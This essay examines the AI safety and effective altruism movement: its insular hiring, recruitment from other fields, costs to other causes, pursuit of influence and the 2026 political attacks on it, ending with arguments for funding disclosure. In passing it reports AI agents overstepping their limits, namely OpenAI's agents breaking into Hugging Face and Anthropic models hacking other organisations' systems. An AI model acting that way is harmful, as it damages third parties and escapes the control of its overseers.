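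In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk was not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. In a 2024 version, they say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of an enormous amount of future value. It depends on ethical assumptions that most people don't share, such as transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Cremer and Kemp consider it undemocratic for such an unrepresentative group to speak for humanity.

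Someone who rejects all those assumptions may still not want to die in a disaster caused by AI, so much of the case for safety work survives the criticism. The criticism applies more to choices between risks, such as how much present people should give up to protect a distant future. Wider consultation might improve those choices, but it could also leave the field with too few new ideas. Almost everybody dismissed the risks from AI when the first researchers began studying them, and a funder that needed broad agreement would probably have done the same.

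Shared mistakes matter because they don't cancel out. If 1,000 people make independent errors, the average of their estimates is very accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is only about as accurate as that of five independent people. Members of this community take the same courses, apply to the same funders and often live with one another, so their errors are very likely to be correlated to some degree. A large grantmaker that favors one method can create jobs in it. The people who take those jobs then train newcomers, who later judge other people's work by what they have learned.

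Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a possible example of this loss. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the rush into mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to the subject keep reinventing existing methods. Another critique likens research on whether AI systems scheme against people to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what they saw. It also says that the papers on scheming come largely from a small, overlapping set of authors. These criticisms don't prove that either line of research is wrong. Even Transformer, which published them, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

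Selection can increase the uniformity. MATS found that applicants were most likely to get in with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation, but having such a reference was only modestly related to how mentors later rated the fellow. Five people involved in hiring told the 2026 interviewers about "values" questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended.

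Employers have reasons to want colleagues who share their outlook. A small team can move faster if its members agree on the aim and use the same terms. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks even the fastest conferences, which take about three months to publish a paper, are too slow for work on the newest models. But shared understanding helps more with doing a task quickly than with deciding which task to do. An evaluator might therefore hire insiders to run urgent tests and pay sceptical outsiders to challenge its plans and conclusions.

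### Recruits from other professions

In 2026 Transformer argued that AI safety needed a broader base. A protest at Anthropic's office that March had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, whose signs were full of inside jokes. Yet in a recent NBC News poll, AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, America's immigration enforcement agency. Many people were worried about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Safety advocates had feared that taking up these concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation. Transformer thought that doing so might instead help get extinction risk into legislation, provided existing advocates gave up some control of the message.

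The argument for a coalition is plausible because politicians need votes and the movement has few. But people who are angry about lost jobs may be content with a law on redundancy pay. A coalition would help with catastrophic risk mainly where its members' demands overlap, as they do on automated AI research, which threatens both jobs and human control of AI. Its members would also need a real say in its decisions, and preventing extinction might not be their first priority.

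Organisations are making some effort to recruit more widely. 80,000 Hours has appealed to marketers, event planners and officials with no background in AI. MATS has added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, while the Tarbell and Frame fellowships train people in journalism and communications. Successif and High Impact Professionals advise experienced workers who want to move into the field.

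These recruits then meet employers who may not recognise what they offer. One person with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound, although public health workers often have to act fast on poor information. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the post's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't include the word "fieldbuilding". Another commenter was unconvinced, noting that the Sierra Club has about 4 million members and chapters in every American state, and that labour, religious and social justice groups have been organising people for decades. Employers could surely avoid the job title problem by advertising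 for organisers.

### What other causes lose

No one seems to have published a count of the people who have left global health, animal welfare, academia or ordinary public service for AI safety. Transformer points out that effective altruists do only a small part of the world's work on global health and animal welfare, whereas they dominate AI safety. A few hundred people changing fields could therefore transform AI safety while barely affecting global health. The damage would fall mostly on small organisations that depend on the movement for staff, such as a farm animal charity that lost its director. Some of those who leave could still help animals by working on how AI will treat them, which Dickens thinks is neglected, with less than 5% of the resources for AI safety.

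Academia has no shortage of students. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety is a very popular subject there. Universities lose more when experienced researchers leave, because these researchers train students and can criticise AI companies without depending on them for a salary. Early-career academics also risk more than most. 80,000 Hours warns that switching to AI safety would probably weaken their prospects in academia, so Rodriguez's suggestion that people return to their old work once the danger has passed is least realistic for them.

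The movement brings people into public service as well as drawing them out, and some of those who leave would have left anyway. Interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* linked the recent interest from experienced workers partly to job losses in government, nonprofits and large technology companies. The public loses nothing more when a dismissed official finds work in AI safety, but a capable official who resigns from a health department may leave a gap for months.

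Donations may also fall when people take lower-paid jobs. Suppose 1,000 people each gave $10,000 a year to malaria charities and stopped when they moved into AI safety. The charities would lose $10 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. But if a good charity can save a life for $5,000, that money would have saved 2,000 lives a year. Even a loss too small to notice in global health budgets can be a large part of the good those 1,000 people could have done.

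## Does seeking influence provoke distrust and opposition?

People in AI safety share funders, courses and friendships, which may make them think alike and also makes them look like a faction to outsiders. In July 2024, two years before the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, a researcher who shared their worry about AI warned that the field's methods would make enemies.

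### A warning from inside

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He wasn't accusing anyone of selfishness. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favoring people who worry about AI when giving out jobs and grants, and recruiting students. Each of these can be sensible, but outsiders can't see motives, and people who wanted power for its own sake would do most of the same things.

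Ngo thought the community sought influence more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result, and partly because many of them believe the rest of the world will act too late. He offered no measurements to support the comparison, and trade unions and churches also raise money and recruit young people. A clearer difference is that union members can usually vote out their leaders.

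Ngo then argued that societies defend themselves against groups that gather power. People judge a proposal partly by who would gain from it, even when the stated reasons are good, because people often invent reasons afterwards. By 2024 the backlash included criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and a movement for faster, open-source AI. Ngo expected the backlash to get worse as AI became more important, because people who are very good at power struggles would join in.

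He suggested doing more work that outsiders would see as legitimate, such as informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that people who believe it is their job to ensure that AI goes well need everyone else to follow the plan, so they try to control others, meet resistance, and conclude that they need more control. He thought this point might matter most in practice.

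Will Aldred replied on the movement's forum that the community should also get better at winning power struggles. Lukas Gloor thought that anyone who still dismissed AI risk probably lacked an important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said that people who took the risk seriously usually lacked a different kind, because people good with very abstract ideas are seldom good at operating in fast-moving institutions. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman and lost within five days fit that description fairly well. Their defeat is also a reason to doubt Aldred's advice, since a group without much political skill should avoid contests that depend on it.

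A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of party politics. The reviewer argued that American voters are now so thoroughly sorted by party that any prominent issue becomes partisan, so advocates have to accept more polarisation to get more attention, however politely they behave. By 2026 AI safety was a political fight, but Republicans were arguing about it with one another as well as with Democrats.

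### Who elected them?

Ngo argues that seeking power may fail, but the democratic objection applies even if it succeeds. Voters can remove a senator but not the foundation that pays the senator's adviser, and they may never learn about the payments. If a few donors also fund the think tank that proposes a rule, the journalist who covers it and the evaluator who would apply it, the public may think that several independent parties agree when they all depend on the same donors.

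Politico raised this concern about congressional fellows in 2023, and others have since broadened it. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared effective altruism to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that both vanguards claim special knowledge, the old one of where history was going and the new one of the probabilities, and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. Criticism from the left is similar. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a coalition with money, media and lobbying power, whose philosophy gives the very rich a moral excuse for getting richer, though the article exempts many individual members from this charge.

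The usual reply is that every interest group pays experts and tries to get them heard. This is true, and the movement's opponents do it very well. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk recently spoke to President Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it. In May, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, got him to scrap an executive order that officials had spent months negotiating. Trump later signed a weaker version. None of the four holds elected office, and some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation.

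But that others do it shows only that the practice is normal. When Huang argues against limits on AI, everyone knows that he sells chips. An adviser on a philanthropic salary seems neutral, so a legislator has less reason to discount the advice. This supports David Skaggs's argument for disclosure in the case of the Horizon fellows.

Sankar's comparison would also condemn a lot of ordinary regulation. Aviation officials restrict airlines based on specialists' risk estimates, and people accept this because legislators gave the officials their powers and can take them away. By that standard, helping to draft a bill that Congress then debates is fairly easy to defend, much more so than a private understanding between a few companies reached by people who used to share a house, even if that understanding makes AI safer.

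### The attacks of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies and the US government to slow AI development together. Within three days the administration was attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. Sacks described organisations linked to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for regulation and could handicap the United States against other countries.

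The following week, a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The adviser accuses the effective altruism movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", hypothetical future people over the living, and possibly machine minds over Americans. The memo also lists Amodei among the people who built the EA network.

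The charge about foreigners is a hostile description of a real practice. Effective altruists generally count lives equally, and a dollar buys more health in a poor country than in America, so much of their giving goes abroad. The charge about future people fits what some longtermists argue but not where most of the money goes. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had received much more than AI for many years.

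The shrimp come from research on animal welfare. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, DataRepublican cites estimates from the think tank Rethink Priorities that give 32 shrimp, or three chickens, the same "moral weight" as one human. DataRepublican, a critic of the movement, acknowledges that Rethink Priorities did not claim to establish the absolute worth of lives. The estimates compare how intensely different animals might feel pleasure and pain, under particular assumptions. People can find them absurd, but they are not advice to save shrimp before one's own family.

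The claim about Amodei is exaggerated. He has close personal ties to the movement, but he didn't start it. The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but it doesn't directly connect any of them to him.

Sacks's phrase has some basis too, since a few donors do fund many of the groups that want stricter rules. The sums in circulation are less reliable. A New York Post article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, cited the Bull Moose Project's figure of $5.9 billion already spent by a "tight network of donors" centred on Coefficient Giving. The article presented this as spending by "doomers", which Pixel Envy calls deceptive. The total is close to everything Moskovitz and Tuna have given, including for global health, so it can't be the amount spent on AI safety. Another figure, $611 million, combines donations to candidates, political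 groups and AI safety organisations.

### Links and plans

In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Washington Examiner, 17 September), Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. At least one such tie is well documented, since Moskovitz has backed both Anthropic and many safety groups. This gives those groups a conflict of interest, but doesn't show that they act for Anthropic.

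In October The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government slowdown, using the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Its case is a sequence of events and connections:

| Event | Connection reported | What would still need evidence |
|---|---|---|
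| 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduce AI bills | Anthropic ranks high on both men's lists of contributors | The money affected the bills |
| 28 July: 1,300 employees of AI companies sign an open letter | The nonprofits Guidelight and Encode helped to organise it; Encode has donors in the EA network | A donor asked for the letter |
| 26 August: METR and Redwood Research report on the incident | The authors and their employers have many ties to EA | The ties changed the findings |
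| 8 September: Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | A newspaper interview was ready, and advocates spread his posts within minutes | Somebody directed him to resign |
| 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay | He has old friends in the movement | He and the others were following one plan |

Some of the newspaper's details are misleading. Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates, so a company listed as a contributor is normally there because its employees and political action committee donated. Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an existing one, so it can't have originated with the incident. The newspaper links one of Guidelight's leaders to Sam Bankman-Fried through $17.9 million that FTX's charitable fund gave to Longview Philanthropy, but that leader was a director at Longview in 2024 and 2025, long after FTX collapsed. It also credits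 Jaan Tallinn with founding and leading the Future of Life Institute, but the institute had several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its president.

Coxon's announcement was clearly planned. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted from a new account with no followers. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to Anthropic, Wilcox (2026) writes that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for him. But people who want attention for an announcement often brief a journalist in advance, and the planning doesn't show who else was involved in his decision.

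Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a blog post defending Sacks, makes a narrower case. It identifies three advocates who shared Coxon's posts within 15 minutes, including one from Encode and one from the AI Futures Project. A fund associated with Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for AI Futures. The post acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. It also repeats a fair question from Sacks about what Coxon had revealed. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered "No, not yet." His warning was a forecast by someone who knew the industry well, so it deserves attention, but it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

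Connections of this kind are weak evidence of a plan because they are easy to find. The Stanford Review includes whom one researcher used to date. Suppose an investigator checks each person in AI safety for five kinds of link: an account on the movement's forum, a job at an EA organisation, a grant to their employer, a political donation, or a friend in the network. If each link has a 30% chance of turning up and the five are independent, 83% of people will have at least one. The investigator would find nearly as many links among people who had never spoken to each other about a slowdown.

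The break-in was an accident at OpenAI, so the most anyone could have planned was to use such an event if it happened. Critics can reasonably dislike that strategy, but parts of the movement recommend it openly, as Ethan Elasky did in his advice to researchers. The supposed participants also didn't behave like a disciplined team. Musk and Altman had fought each other in court only months before they both endorsed Amodei's essay, and in November 80,000 Hours published Rob Wiblin's attack on Anthropic's draft bill.

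### No leader, and a worried public

People in the movement say it has no leader who could run such a plan. Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of Giving What We Can, told AFP that having no leader or spokesperson was a good thing, even if it meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Another conference-goer said effective altruists shared values and not an identity. These points answer the charge of a single plan well, but they do less to address worries about concentrated influence. A dominant funder can shape a field without giving orders, because people can guess which projects it will support. Having no leader also means nobody can promise change on the movement's behalf.

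The breadth of public concern is a stronger reply. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini also suggests that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration's campaign began, though a single poll can't establish that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute on a declaration endorsed by Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, but cautions that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Inside the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pushed for more scrutiny of AI. Bessent worried that AI cyberattacks could damage the banks, a concern that doesn't depend on effective altruist ideas.

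Attacks on motives also leave the arguments unanswered. The Economist made this point in a leader that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, complaining that critics find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". The Economist thinks it too crude to call the movement cultish and undemocratic, although it also calls the movement dangerous. Motives matter when people have to take a claim on trust. If a researcher says that extinction is 10% likely, a listener who can't check the reasoning may sensibly ask who pays the researcher. Motives matter much less for claims about events like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself confirmed.

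The movement's pursuit of influence probably did not cause the administration's hostility. Forlini says that officials feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that depended on AI companies. They would probably have opposed a slowdown whoever proposed it. The network of grants and friendships had existed for years, and the attacks intensified when prominent people asked for something the administration didn't want. The movement's methods supplied material for those attacks, so Ngo's mechanism explains the form of the reaction better than its timing.

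### What distrust has cost

The distrust is easiest to see in outside evaluation. In September Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) responded that METR wasn't independent, because it grew out of a centre led by Amodei's former housemate Paul Christiano, its chief executive had EA ties as a student, and several of its staff came from Oxford. The link to Christiano is a good reason to question METR's independence, but the Oxford backgrounds hardly are. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) adds that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. If private and public money both disqualify an evaluator,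 almost all the remaining funding would have to come from the AI companies themselves.

Distrust may also be influencing legislation. The evidence is Elasky's second-hand account of rules that would limit evaluation to businesses and bar those with certain ties to AI companies. If Congress adopted them, the rules would exclude much of the existing expertise and leave the work to businesses that may want the companies they test to hire them again.

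A narrower rule could deal with the conflict while excluding fewer evaluators. Suppose there are 100 capable evaluators, including 20 who recently left each of three AI companies. Barring all recent employees would leave 40 people, while barring them only from testing their former employer would leave 80 for each company. The same approach could work for funders if an evaluator published their holdings and declined to test the companies they had invested in. It would be awkward for METR if this ruled out Anthropic, but METR could still examine OpenAI and Google.

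Distrust can also make attempts to correct a partisan image look suspicious. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes the origins of Humans First, an AI campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Yet the article also quotes a critique that accuses the safety movement of a pattern: "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". Advocates look partisan if they work only with Democrats, but recruiting Republicans now makes them look as though they only want to appear bipartisan.

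Cases of people losing a government job over ties to the movement are harder to find. Offices rarely explain why they reject a candidate, so there may be many such cases or none. In the nearest documented example, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One official told Curi and Caputo that this was because "Dario's a little too weird", which might refer to effective altruism, but might as easily refer to his manner or his politics.

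There is better evidence that people distance themselves from the label. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee, said it was not a theme of the company. Both may be describing their views accurately, but a reader who learns that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky may suspect her of hiding something, even though the marriage is public. If true, "My husband helped to build it, and I disagree with parts of it" would be less likely to raise that suspicion than an answer about terminology.

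### Would openness help?

One reader of Ngo advised people who want access to explain why they want it, reveal their biases and offer to answer uncomfortable questions. But this also gives critics material. The Stanford Review worked largely from forum accounts, donation records and donor lists that organisations had published themselves, so more disclosure would have given it more links to report.

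Still, hiding ties is unwise when so many people are looking for them. If a journalist's discovery of a hidden tie does three times as much damage as announcing it would have done, disclosure is better whenever the chance of discovery is above one in three. The chance is surely higher than that for a funder's grants or a senior official's former employer, though it may be lower for a junior aide who once attended a reading group.

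Financial interests and beliefs also differ in principle. A salary, a grant or a block of shares gives somebody a reason to favour a particular decision, and the public has a fair claim to know about it. A belief picked up at university is more like a religion or a party preference. Requiring every aide to declare such a belief would turn disclosure into a test of opinion and penalise those who answered honestly.

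Institutions are therefore better placed than individuals to disclose funding first. A fellow who raises the subject alone may lose a job to a quieter candidate, but if Horizon published its main donors and the share each gave, every fellow would face the same question. Journalism has a usable model. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that NBC told its audience that the Tarbell Center paid a fellow's salary and got some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write. Readers can't easily verify that, but they can judge the article knowing who funded the reporter.

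Student groups could adopt a similar rule. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, a hostile article in a student magazine, alleges that paid organisers attend classes and pose as undergraduates. Paid organisers do exist, but the deception is the magazine's claim. Organisers could easily remove the suspicion by saying at the start who pays them.

Openness about funding is likely to matter to officials such as Bessent, who already worry about AI and need to decide whose advice to trust. They may get a second opinion if a report discloses that Coefficient Giving paid for it, but if they first learn this from an opponent's memo, they may not read the report at all. Openness won't persuade people who oppose the policy anyway, and it doesn't make funding less concentrated.
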